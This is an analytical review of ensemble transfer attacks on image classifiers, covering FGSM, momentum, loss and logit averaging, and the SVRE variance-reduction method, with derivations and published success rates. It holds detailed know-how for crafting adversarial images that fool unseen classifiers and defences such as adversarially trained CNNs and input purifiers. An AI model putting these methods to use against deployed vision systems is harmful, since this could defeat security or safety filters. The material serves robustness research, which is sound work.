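# Gradient disagreement, variance reduction and adaptive weights in ensemble transfer attacks on image classifiers

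## Attacking several models at once and how their gradients disagree

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that an image classifier gives it a wrong label, although a person still sees the same object. The classifiers are neural networks of two main families. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) slide small filters across the picture, while the newer vision transformers (ViTs) cut it into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. An attacker with full access to a network can compute how its error changes with each pixel, then change the pixels to increase that error.

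Often the attacker has no such access. They can then craft the image on other classifiers, the surrogate models, and send it to the one they want to fool, the target model. If the target misclassifies it too, the attack has transferred. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred such attacks and scores them by attack success rate, the share of adversarial images that the target misclassifies. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses a fooling rate, which leaves out images that failed to fool the surrogate. The two rates are nearly equal when almost every image fools the surrogate, which is usually the case. Most experiments concern untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the target model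 must output a wrong label that the attacker chose.

"Slightly" usually means that an original image $x$ and its adversarial version $x^{adv}$ satisfy $\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which bounds the largest change to any single colour value. The common limit is 16/255, which means that on a scale from 0 to 255, no value may change by more than 16, or about 6% of the range. Some experiments use 8/255 instead, and a success rate under one limit is a poor guide to the rate under the other.

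### The base attacks

Let $J(x,y)$ be the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the true label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists how fast the loss rises with each colour value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

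The sign function replaces every positive entry of the gradient with +1 and every negative entry with −1, so each colour value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear around $x$, no other change within the limit would raise it more. Goodfellow and his co-authors took the success of such a crude method as evidence that neural networks behave in a largely linear way.

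Over a distance of 16 colour steps the linear picture starts to fail. The iterative version, I-FGSM, therefore takes $T$ smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon$ moves any value outside the limit back inside it. The standard setting is ten steps of size $\alpha = 1.6/255$, which add up to 16/255.

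I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost without fail and transfers badly. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attacked the CNN Inception-v3 and tested the images on its relative Inception-v4. The single FGSM step fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the target on 28.2%. Ten steps of I-FGSM raised the first figure to 100% and lowered the second to 22.8%. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along its sign:

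$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

Dividing by the sum of absolute values, $\|\cdot\|_1$, puts gradients from different steps on one scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. Dong and colleagues found the best transfer near $\mu = 1$, where the method adds up all the normalised gradients so far. With momentum, the success rate on Inception-v4 rose to 48.8%, while the rate on the surrogate stayed at 100%. Successive steps also pointed in more similar directions than under I-FGSM. They argue that this explains the better transfer, because a steadier path is less likely to end in a region where the loss is high only for the surrogate.

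### Averaging over several surrogates

An attack with momentum still depends on the peculiarities of a single surrogate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, proposed attacking several models at once, on the hypothesis that an image that fools many models is more likely to fool another. They averaged the probabilities that the surrogates assigned to each label and attacked that average. With four surrogates and a fifth network as the target, the target correctly labelled at most 6% of the untargeted adversarial images. With one surrogate, the figure ranged from 5% to 39%, even though those images had larger alterations. The gain was greater for targeted attacks. Other models assigned the attacker's chosen label to at most 4% of the images made with one surrogate, and to between 11% and 46% of those made with four.

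Dong and colleagues compared this scheme with two others that most later work has taken up. One averages the losses of the $K$ surrogates:

$$J_{loss}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k(x,y)$$

The other averages the logits $l_k(x)$, the raw scores that a network produces for each label before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$J_{logit}(x,y) = -\log\Big[\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} l_k(x)\Big)\Big]_y$$

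Both give every surrogate equal weight, and "plain averaging" covers both (papers in this field often abbreviate it as Ens). They are not the same attack. Differentiation commutes with the sum in the first formula, so the gradient of the averaged loss is exactly the average of the surrogates' gradients. In the second formula the softmax comes after the averaging. Write $A_k$ for the matrix of derivatives of surrogate $k$'s logits with respect to the image, $p_k$ for its probabilities, $\bar p$ for the probabilities from the averaged logits and $\mathbf{1}_y$ for the vector with a 1 at the true label and 0 elsewhere. Then

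$$\nabla J_{loss} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k A_k^\top (p_k - \mathbf{1}_y), \qquad \nabla J_{logit} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k A_k^\top (\bar p - \mathbf{1}_y)$$

Under logit averaging, the surrogates share one error term instead of each having its own. Suppose there are two labels and two surrogates, and the wrong label already leads by 4 logits in the first surrogate while the true label leads by 4 in the second. Loss averaging multiplies the first surrogate's contribution by 0.98 and the second's by 0.02, so nearly all the weight goes to a model that the image already fools. Logit averaging multiplies both by 0.5. This may be partly why averaging logits worked better in Dong and colleagues' experiments. With MI-FGSM, three CNN surrogates and a fourth CNN as the target, it beat averaging losses by 4.4 to 8.7 percentage points, depending on the target.

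### Cosine, conflict and variance

Let $g_k = \nabla_x J_k(x,y)$ be surrogate $k$'s gradient at the current image. The standard measure of how far two gradients agree is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(g_i,g_j) = \frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|_2\,\|g_j\|_2}$$

which equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Gradient disagreement is any value below 1. Gradient conflict is the strict case in which the dot product $g_i\cdot g_j$ is negative, so that a small step along one surrogate's gradient lowers the other's loss. Orthogonal gradients disagree without conflicting.

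Gradient variance measures the spread around the mean gradient $\bar g$:

$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|g_k-\bar g\|_2^2$$

The variance depends on both the directions and the lengths of the gradients. Two gradients that point the same way with lengths 1 and 3 have a cosine of 1 and a variance of 1, so a method can lower the variance without reducing any difference in direction. For gradients of length 1 with the same cosine $c$ between every pair, the formula reduces to $V = \frac{K-1}{K}(1-c)$, so the variance measures only disagreement in direction.

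Liu and colleagues published the clearest measurements. Averaged over 100 ImageNet images, the cosine between gradients was 0.03 or 0.04 for pairs of their three ResNets, which are CNNs that differ only in depth, and 0.01 between the CNN GoogLeNet and any ResNet. They described the gradients as almost orthogonal. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), who introduced the variance-reducing method SVRE in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, also called the cosines between their CNNs "extremely low", based on one sampled image. They compared only the signs of the gradient entries, so a cosine of 0.02, for example, means that 51% of the signs match. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), who proposed the reweighting method AdaEA in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, added ViTs to the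 comparison. They found that models with more similar architectures had more similar gradients, and that the gap between CNNs and ViTs was especially wide.

The small positive average cosines of Liu and colleagues look like real agreement between the networks, spread thinly over many pixels. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.01 is about four times that size, and 0.04 is about fifteen times. Averages vary even less by chance, because positive and negative values cancel, so the mean over 100 independent random pairs would have a standard deviation of only about 0.0003. Real gradients are smoother than random noise, since their values at neighbouring pixels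 tend to be similar, so their chance cosines would vary more widely but still centre on zero.

Their other results suggest that the cosine at the original image predicts transfer poorly. A cosine of 0.02 implies that a very small step along one network's gradient raises another's loss only 2% as fast as a step along that other network's own gradient would. Yet one-step attacks along a single network's gradient made the other four networks misclassify 75% to 93% of the images, while random noise of about the same average size made them misclassify 14% to 33%. Both changes were larger than a 16/255 limit allows, so the attack's success rates are higher than they would be under that limit. Liu and colleagues offered a partial explanation based on decision boundaries, where a network switches from one label to another. In a plane through one test image, the boundaries of all five networks lined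 up closely, so a change that moved the image across one boundary tended to move it across the others. One plane through one image is weak evidence, but aligned boundaries would explain how networks with nearly orthogonal gradients can misclassify the same altered image.

### What averaging does to gradients that disagree

Suppose four surrogates have gradients of length 1 that are all orthogonal to one another. Their mean has length $\frac{1}{2}$, and its dot product with each gradient is $\frac{1}{4}$, so its cosine with each is $\frac{1}{4} / \frac{1}{2} = 0.5$. A small step along the mean raises all four losses, each by half as much as a step of the same length along its own gradient would. For $K$ orthogonal gradients of equal length, the cosine is $1/\sqrt K$. If the four gradients have pairwise cosines of 0.03 instead of zero, each gradient's cosine with the mean rises to 0.52.

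Averaging can still work when the surrogates' gradients are orthogonal. Liu and colleagues argued that the ensemble's direction must then be almost orthogonal to each gradient, so moving along it may require a large distortion. But with four orthogonal gradients of equal length, the mean is only 60 degrees from each. Their conclusion fits gradients of unequal length better. If two orthogonal gradients have lengths 10 and 1, their mean has a cosine of 0.995 with the longer and only 0.1 with the shorter. Their own one-step attacks on four-network ensembles also worked reasonably well, and the surrogates misclassified between 83% and 99% of the resulting images.

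If $g_2 = -g_1$, the mean gradient is zero and no small step raises both losses. When the two gradients have equal length, a small step along the mean raises both losses at any cosine above −1, though more slowly as the cosine falls. When their lengths differ, the averaged step can lower one of the losses. It lowers surrogate 2's loss whenever $\|g_2\| < -\cos(g_1,g_2)\,\|g_1\|$. At a cosine of −0.6, for example, this happens if the first gradient is three times as long as the second.

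All of this describes a step along the mean gradient itself, and the base attacks step along its sign. Take two orthogonal gradients in an image with three colour values:

$$g_1 = (4, 3, 3), \qquad g_2 = (3, -2, -2), \qquad \bar g = (3.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$$

A small step along $\bar g$ raises both losses, since $\bar g\cdot g_1 = 17$ and $\bar g\cdot g_2 = 8.5$. The sign of the mean is $(1,1,1)$, which gives the two small entries the same magnitude as the large one. Its dot product is 10 with $g_1$ and −1 with $g_2$, so a small step along it lowers the second surrogate's loss, even though the two gradients do not conflict.

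Near-cancellation causes a different problem. The gradients $(1,-1)$ and $(-0.99,\ 0.98)$ almost cancel, leaving a mean of $(0.005,\ -0.01)$. A step proportional to that mean would hardly move the image. The sign step uses only the signs of this small remainder and moves every colour value by the full $\alpha$ in the direction $(1,-1)$, which helps the attack on the first surrogate but sets back the attack on the second by nearly as much.

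Examples with three-entry vectors exaggerate the danger. If the entries of four gradients behaved like independent Gaussian noise over 150,528 colour values, the sign of their mean would still have a cosine of about 0.4 with each gradient, compared with 0.5 for the mean. Taking the sign would then make the step somewhat less efficient but would not turn it against any of the four gradients. How close real ensembles come to this case depends on how often their gradients conflict and how much the gradients differ in length, which an average cosine does not measure.

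### Success on the surrogates and success on the target

In the experiments below, which all use a limit of 16/255 and ten steps, plain averaging fools its own surrogates almost every time even though their gradients disagree, but its success rate varies enormously between targets. The adversarially trained targets are CNNs whose training data included adversarial images.

| Experiment (plain averaging) | Base attack | Surrogates fooled | Target | Target fooled |
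|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, three CNN surrogates | MI-FGSM | 99.5–99.6% | a fourth ordinary CNN | 69.6–87.9% |
| Xiong and colleagues, four CNN surrogates | I-FGSM | 99.6–100% | three adversarially trained CNNs | 15.7–27.1% |
| Xiong and colleagues, four CNN surrogates | MI-FGSM | 99.5–99.9% | three adversarially trained CNNs | 32.3–50.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, four CNN surrogates | MI-FGSM | 99.4–100% | an ordinary ViT | 32.2% |

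Dong and colleagues explained such gaps by comparing crafting an adversarial image to training a model. The pixels correspond to the parameters, the surrogates to the training data, the target to the test set, and transfer to generalisation. On this view, momentum and additional surrogates help for the same reasons that better optimisers and more data help in ordinary training, and near-perfect success on the surrogates combined with failure on the target is overfitting. The analogy also suggests that overfitting is likely to be severe, since an attacker with four surrogates is fitting 150,528 adjustable values to four training examples, constrained only by the limit $\epsilon$.

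Later ensemble methods build on this analogy and attribute overfitting to disagreement between the surrogates' gradients. In the SVRE paper, Xiong and colleagues argue that the surrogates' optimization paths differ widely, and that averaging without accounting for the variance between them leads to a poor local optimum, where the image is fitted to this particular ensemble. By their reasoning, reducing the disagreement should produce an image that also fools unseen models. Chen and colleagues add that surrogate gradients sometimes point in opposing directions, and they treat the link between disagreement and overfitting as proven, citing the SVRE paper. But Xiong and colleagues proposed the link only as a hypothesis. They supported it with their method's higher success rates, which could have other causes, and did not measure whether images with more gradient variance transfer worse.

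An ensemble also needs its surrogates to differ. If they agreed perfectly at every image, averaging them would amount to attacking one model. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results of attacks that build an ensemble from variants of a single network largely to a lack of diversity among its members. The low score on the ViT in the table may also have a simpler explanation than disagreement, since all four surrogates were CNNs and none resembled the target. Making those four gradients agree might only expose a weakness that CNNs share.

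Experiments that distinguish these explanations must account fairly for what each attack uses, counting computation on the surrogates separately from queries to the target. The attacker owns the surrogates, and computation on them is measured in gradient evaluations, each of which is one forward and one backward pass through one surrogate. Plain averaging with four surrogates and ten steps uses 40 gradient evaluations per image. A target query is an input that the attacker sends to the target to see its answer. The target's owner can meter these queries, charge for them or notice them. Plain averaging needs no target queries to craft an image. Liu and colleagues submitted 400 finished adversarial images to the commercial service Clarifai.com only to measure success.

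Xiong and colleagues use "queries", confusingly, to mean passes through the surrogates, which take computing time but reveal nothing to the target's owner. An attack that adjusts its weights using the target's replies also needs queries to the target, and it solves an easier problem than an attack that must choose an image without any reply.

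## SVRE: reducing the variance between models' gradients

Xiong and colleagues build on the analogy between crafting an adversarial image and training a network. Their attack, SVRE (stochastic variance reduced ensemble), takes a training algorithm that reduces the variance between the gradients of individual examples and applies it to the gradients of the surrogate models.

### Variance reduction in training

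The algorithm is stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG), which Johnson and Zhang introduced in *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent using Predictive Variance Reduction* (2013). Training minimises the average loss over $n$ examples,

$$P(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi_i(w)$$

where $w$ holds the network's parameters and $\psi_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The gradient of $P$ takes $n$ gradient computations per step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws one example at random and uses its gradient alone. This is right on average, but any single draw can be far off. The error persists even at the minimum, where the $n$ gradients sum to zero although most of them are not zero themselves. With steps of a fixed size, SGD therefore keeps jumping around the minimum. Smaller steps stop the jumping but slow the training.

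SVRG keeps the steps large and corrects each draw. At intervals it stores a snapshot $\tilde w$ of the parameters and computes the full gradient there, $\tilde\mu=\nabla P(\tilde w)$. Then come $m$ cheap steps of the form

$$w_t = w_{t-1}-\eta\,\big(\nabla\psi_i(w_{t-1})-\nabla\psi_i(\tilde w)+\tilde\mu\big)$$

with a fresh random $i$ each time. The difference $\nabla\psi_i(\tilde w)-\tilde\mu$ is the error that example $i$ would have caused at the snapshot, and SVRG subtracts it on the assumption that the error has changed little since. These errors average to zero over all examples, so the corrected gradient is still right on average. Close to the minimum, the two gradients of example $i$ almost cancel and $\tilde\mu$ is almost zero, so the noise dies out without any shrinking of the steps.

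For smooth convex losses with a strongly convex average, Johnson and Zhang proved that the expected excess loss falls by a constant factor with every snapshot if $m$ is large enough. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, they advised starting close to a local minimum. They used ordinary SGD to get there and set $m$ to $5n$.

This algorithm is an odd fit for ensemble attacks, because SGD is meant for large $n$ and an attacker typically has only three or four surrogates. Plain averaging uses all of them at every step, so its gradient has no sampling noise. SVRE introduces that noise by drawing one surrogate at a time, then removes part of it. The starting point also goes against Johnson and Zhang's advice, because an attack tries to maximise the loss but begins at the original image, where the loss is usually low.

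### The attack step by step

Each of SVRE's $T$ outer steps contains $M$ inner steps on a trial image. With MI-FGSM as the base attack, one outer step runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient $g_t^{ens}$ of the ensemble loss at the current image $x_t$.
2. Copy $x_t$ to a trial image $\tilde x_0$ and set an inner running sum $\tilde G_0$ to zero.
3. Repeat $M$ times: draw a surrogate $k$ at random, compute the corrected gradient, add it to the running sum and move the trial image:

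$$\tilde g_m=\nabla_x J_k(\tilde x_m,y)-\nabla_x J_k(x_t,y)+g_t^{ens}$$

$$\tilde G_{m+1}=\mu_2\,\tilde G_m+\tilde g_m,\qquad \tilde x_{m+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{\tilde x_m+\beta\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\tilde G_{m+1})\}$$

4. Discard the trial image but keep the running sum, and use it to move the real one:

$$G_{t+1}=\mu_1\,G_t+\tilde G_M,\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(G_{t+1})\}$$

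The published pseudocode divides $g_t^{ens}$ by $K$, although the ensemble loss is already an average. This is probably a mistake, because the extra division would bias the corrected gradient.

In the first inner step the trial image is still $x_t$, so the two gradients of surrogate $k$ cancel and $\tilde g_0$ equals $g_t^{ens}$ whichever surrogate was drawn. SVRE therefore begins every inner loop with the step that plain averaging would take. After that the trial image can move far from $x_t$. Xiong and colleagues set the inner step size $\beta$ to 1.6/255, the same as the outer one, and used 16 inner steps for four surrogates. A colour value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the 16/255 limit after ten inner steps. The first inner loop alone has more steps than a complete ten-step attack, but at the end of it the real image moves by only 1.6/255.

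They also set both decay factors to 1, so $\tilde G_M$ is the sum of all the corrected gradients along the path. If the random draws picked every surrogate equally often, and the ensemble loss were the average of the surrogates' losses, the corrections would cancel exactly and the outer step would use the sum of the uncorrected gradients at the same trial images. In practice the draws are uneven. With 16 draws from four surrogates, each comes up four times on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. The correction makes up for this unevenness and also changes the path of the trial image.

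### What the correction removes

A quadratic approximation of the losses around $x_t$ shows how the correction works. Let $d=\tilde x_m-x_t$ be the displacement of the trial image, $b_k$ surrogate $k$'s gradient at $x_t$, and $H_k$ the negative of its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), so that $H_k d$ is the amount by which the gradient falls as the image moves by $d$:

$$J_k(x_t+d)=J_k(x_t)+b_k\cdot d-\tfrac12\,d^\top H_k\,d,\qquad \nabla J_k(x_t+d)=b_k-H_k d$$

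If the ensemble loss is the average of the surrogates' losses, its gradient at $x_t$ is the mean $\bar b$, and the corrected gradient becomes

$$\tilde g=(b_k-H_k d)-b_k+\bar b=\bar b-H_k d$$

Surrogate $k$'s own gradient $b_k$ has dropped out. Averaged over $k$, the result is $\bar b-\bar H d$, which is exactly the ensemble's gradient at the trial image, so the estimate is unbiased. The spread of the corrected gradients around this average is

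$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|(H_k-\bar H)\,d\|_2^2$$

which depends only on differences in curvature and grows with the square of the distance.

Take two surrogates and an image with two colour values:

$$b_1=(3,-1),\quad b_2=(-1,3),\quad H_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad H_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad d=(0.2,\ 0.2)$$

At the trial image the surrogates' gradients are $(2.6,\ -1.2)$ and $(-1.2,\ 2.6)$. Their cosine is −0.76, so they clearly conflict, and their variance is 7.22. The corrected gradients are $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $(0.8,\ 0.6)$, with a cosine of 0.96 and a variance of 0.02. Both pairs have the same mean, $(0.7,\ 0.7)$.

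SVRE's correction reduces the error that comes from using one surrogate's gradient instead of the average over all surrogates. Plain averaging does not have this error. The correction does not change the variance between the surrogates' gradients at a given image, which is a property of the surrogates themselves. Xiong and colleagues write that SVRE reduces the gradient variance of the ensemble, which is true of the corrected gradients along the inner path. They did not measure whether the surrogates agree better at the finished image.

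Real losses are not quadratic over such distances, so the correction may remove much less variance than it does in the example. The correction relies on surrogate $k$'s gradient deviating from the ensemble's at the trial image in roughly the way it did at $x_t$. Suppose the deviations at the two images have the same variance $V$ and correlation $\rho$. Their difference then has variance $2(1-\rho)V$. This is a fifth of the original variance at $\rho=0.9$, equal to it at $\rho=0.5$, and double it at $\rho=0$. Xiong and colleagues do not report how similar a surrogate's gradients remain along the inner path.

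The correction may also be too small to matter in the early outer steps. The gradient of the loss contains the factor $p_k-\mathbf 1_y$, which is tiny while the surrogate gives the true label a probability near 1. If that probability is 0.98 at $x_t$ and 0.02 at the trial image, the factor for the true label grows in magnitude from 0.02 to 0.98. Subtracting the old gradient then barely changes the new one, unless the rest of the gradient shrinks greatly. Such a drop in probability is likely within the first inner loop, since ten steps of plain averaging fool nearly every surrogate.

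### Fused logits and sign steps

The estimate is unbiased only if the ensemble loss is the average of the losses $J_k$ from which SVRE draws. For the plain-averaging baseline, Xiong and colleagues averaged logits, following the finding of Dong and colleagues that this works better. If SVRE's ensemble gradient also comes from averaged logits, the average of its corrected gradients over the random draw is

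$$\mathbb E_k[\tilde g_m]=\nabla J_{loss}(\tilde x_m)-\nabla J_{loss}(x_t)+\nabla J_{logit}(x_t)$$

This is generally neither the gradient of the averaged loss at the trial image nor that of the averaged logits.

The two-surrogate case from the comparison of losses and logits shows the size of the effect. If the true label leads by 4 logits in both surrogates at $x_t$, the two ensemble gradients are identical there, so the last two terms cancel and the expected inner step follows the averaged loss. If the trial image is then the one from that comparison, which fools the first surrogate but not the second, SVRE's corrected gradient on average puts nearly all its weight on the first surrogate, whereas averaged logits would weight the two equally. The inner loop can thus drift from averaging logits, the better scheme, towards averaging losses. Unless this drift somehow helps, SVRE's measured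 gains come in spite of it.

Sign steps remove another part of the guarantee, because the sign of an unbiased estimate is not an unbiased estimate of the sign. Suppose that for one colour value the corrected gradients of four surrogates are −1, −1, −1 and 5. Their mean is 0.5, so the ensemble loss rises if the value increases. But a single random draw is negative three times out of four, so the expected move is half a step in the wrong direction. The inner momentum corrects most of this error. If the four numbers stayed the same along the path, the sum of 16 independent draws would have the correct sign about 80% of the time. By then, however, the trial image has already moved through the earlier, less reliable steps, and the limit $\epsilon$ also clips its path. None of Johnson and Zhang's theorem carries over to such an algorithm, so the evidence for SVRE has to come from experiments.

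### Results

Xiong and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten outer steps. They set $M$ to four times the number of surrogates, which gives 16 inner steps for four surrogates and 12 for three. Because SVRE draws its surrogates at random, they ran it with five seeds and reported averages, but not the spread between seeds.

They combined SVRE with five base attacks. Two are I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, and the other three make the gradient less dependent on the exact position or scale of the image. TIM smooths the gradient with a 7 by 7 Gaussian filter, which approximates an attack on many slightly shifted copies of the image. TI-DIM adds random resizing and padding with a probability of one half. SI-TI-DIM also computes gradients on five copies of the image with different brightness scales.

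The first group of targets is four ordinary CNNs: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and a ResNet (101 layers according to the results tables, 152 according to parts of the text). Each was the target in turn, with the other three as surrogates. All four were surrogates for the other two groups, which are three adversarially trained CNNs and nine defences. Most of the defences clean or transform the image before classifying it, for example by JPEG compression or with a network that removes adversarial noise. The table gives average attack success rates.

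| Base attack | Ordinary CNNs: plain averaging → SVRE | Adversarially trained CNNs: plain averaging → SVRE | Nine defences: plain averaging → SVRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 62.83 → 79.02% | 22.43 → 34.05% | 29.39 → 40.40% |
| MI-FGSM | 84.13 → 93.59% | 44.03 → 54.21% | 48.78 → 56.03% |
| TIM | 85.98 → 91.33% | 67.10 → 84.40% | 64.16 → 77.36% |
| TI-DIM | 93.28 → 96.14% | 83.10 → 93.02% | 76.99 → 86.12% |
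| SI-TI-DIM | 97.08 → 98.35% | 94.37 → 97.38% | 89.82 → 93.59% |

SVRE has the higher average in all fifteen comparisons but takes about nine times the computation. It also raised the success rate against the adversarially trained CNNs from 95.5% to 97.9% when added to Admix-TI-DIM, a still stronger base attack that mixes in small portions of pictures from other categories.

The I-FGSM row favors SVRE because plain averaging with I-FGSM has no momentum, while SVRE has it in its inner loop. Xiong and colleagues used momentum there even when the base attack was I-FGSM because it transferred better. Part of the 16-point gain on ordinary CNNs may therefore come from momentum. Switching plain averaging from I-FGSM to MI-FGSM raises its success rate by 21 points, to 84.13%, which is more than SVRE reaches with I-FGSM. The MI-FGSM row is a fairer comparison, although SVRE still has two layers of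 momentum there and plain averaging has one.

On ordinary CNNs, SVRE's gain over plain averaging falls from 16.2 points with I-FGSM to 1.3 with SI-TI-DIM. Most of this decline is a ceiling effect, because plain averaging with SI-TI-DIM fails on only 2.92% of images, and that is the most any method could gain. As a share of the remaining failures, SVRE's gain hardly shrinks. It removes 44% of them with I-FGSM, 60% with MI-FGSM, and between 38% and 43% with the three stronger base attacks. Still, for the extra computation, an attacker who already uses SI-TI-DIM succeeds on only about 13 more images in a thousand.

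Against the adversarially trained CNNs, the gain is largest with TIM, in the middle of the table, at 17.3 points. SVRE removes 15% to 18% of the failures with the two simplest base attacks and more than half with the other three. Against the nine defences, the share rises similarly, from about 15% to nearly 40%. This rise suggests that SVRE and the input transformations reinforce each other, since SVRE should remove a smaller share of the failures once the transformations are in place if both provide the same improvement. The smoothing in TIM may make a surrogate's gradients more alike from one trial image to the next, which the correction depends on, but Xiong and colleagues did not test this.

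SVRE's effect with MI-FGSM varies widely across the nine defences, which the averages don't show. The success rate rose from 75.90% to 89.06% against JPEG compression, but only from 27.30% to 28.46% against NRP, a network that purifies the input. With TIM as the base attack, the gain against NRP was almost 15 points.

SVRE's success rate on the surrogates also stayed high, at 99.8% or more with MI-FGSM and at least 99.3% with every base attack. SVRE's images and those of plain averaging had similar average losses on the surrogates, but SVRE's had much higher average losses on the adversarially trained targets. Xiong and colleagues took this as evidence that SVRE transfers better without weakening the attack on the surrogates. The similar surrogate losses also count against a literal reading of their explanation, that variance reduction helps the attack escape poor local optima. Johnson and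 Zhang proved that variance reduction in training gives faster progress on the training loss. The equivalent here would be a clearly higher loss on the surrogates, which SVRE did not produce.

### The number and size of inner steps

Xiong and colleagues varied $M$ from 0 to 32 in steps of four, with four surrogates and the three adversarially trained CNNs as targets. Success rose with $M$, peaked at about 16 and then fell. They attributed the lower success on either side of the peak to overfitting. In their plots $M=0$ stands for plain averaging, although the pseudocode with $M=0$ would leave the outer gradient at zero. Plain averaging actually corresponds to $M=1$, apart from the normalisation in MI-FGSM, because the first corrected gradient always equals the ensemble gradient.

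They also varied the inner step size $\beta$, doubling it repeatedly from 0.1/255 to 25.6/255. The success rate depended on $\beta$, and the best value differed between base attacks. They still used $\beta=1.6/255$ throughout so that no base attack benefited from its own tuning. Tuning $\beta$ could therefore raise the reported gains somewhat. These trials and the main results used the same three adversarially trained CNNs as targets, so the choice of $M=16$ may favour SVRE slightly on those targets.

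As $\beta$ approaches zero, the trial image stays at $x_t$ and every corrected gradient approaches $g_t^{ens}$, so the variance between them vanishes. The running sum then approaches $M$ times the ensemble gradient, and SVRE with I-FGSM takes the same steps as plain averaging. SVRE can therefore improve on plain averaging only when the trial image moves far enough from $x_t$ for the models' gradients to change, but that movement also makes the correction less accurate.

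### Lower variance or a look ahead

The best-known objection to SVRE's reasoning comes from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a rival method, the Common Weakness Attack. The paper argues that the variance of the surrogates' gradients does not always correlate with generalisation, so a method that only lowers the variance need not transfer better. As evidence it cites *TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021), which studies how defenders can train an ensemble whose members do not share adversarial images.

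Yang and colleagues derived bounds on the probability that an image crafted on one model also fools another. For a targeted attack, they simplify the lower bound to

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ \ge\ C-c\,\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$$

where $\underline S$ is the smallest cosine between the two models' loss gradients over all inputs and labels, and $C$ and $c$ are positive constants that depend on the models and the attack. The bound rises with gradient similarity, so on this point the theory agrees with the intuition behind SVRE. Yang and colleagues add that orthogonal gradients alone do not ensure low transfer. The decision boundaries of two models can lie very close together while their gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere. Low transfer is guaranteed only if the models are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the input changes.

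This supports the objection only indirectly, because Yang and colleagues compare the gradients of a surrogate and a target and did not study variance during an ensemble attack, whereas SVRE concerns the spread among surrogates' gradients. Their result shows that gradient similarity does not fully predict transfer, which fits the finding of Liu and colleagues that adversarial images transfer between networks with nearly orthogonal gradients. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, go further and argue that SVRE suppresses differences between surrogates that would help against targets with a different architecture.

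SVRE's gains could also come from using gradients at several points, rather than from variance reduction. Plain averaging uses only the gradient at the current image. SVRE first moves a trial image, collects gradients at up to 16 points along its path, and then moves the real image along their sum. A direction that raises the loss at many points should depend less on the surrogates' local quirks, just as momentum helps by adding up gradients from past steps.

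A small calculation shows what looking ahead adds. Ignore signs and momentum, use averaged losses, and consider two inner steps of size $\beta$. The first moves the trial image along the mean gradient $\bar g$. At the new position, the average corrected gradient is approximately

$$\bar g(x_t+\beta\bar g)\ \approx\ \bar g+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\|\bar g\|_2^2$$

The second term pulls the image towards places where the mean gradient is longer. Since

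$$\|\bar g\|_2^2=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} g_i\cdot g_j$$

the mean gradient grows longer when the surrogates' gradients agree better, though also when the individual gradients simply grow. Looking ahead can therefore steer the image towards real agreement between the surrogates, which the correction by itself cannot do.

Without the correction, the first inner step follows the gradient of one random surrogate, and the second follows the gradient of another random draw at the new position. Averaged over both draws, these steps give the same two terms. To this order of approximation, the correction leaves the expected direction unchanged and reduces only the scatter around it. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, found the same kind of term in training. Successive steps on different batches of data increase the inner product between the batches' gradients,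 so a step on one batch also improves performance on another. SVRE's sign steps and long inner paths lie well outside the range where such an expansion is accurate, so the expansion shows a possible mechanism but can't be used to measure how much of the gain comes from it.

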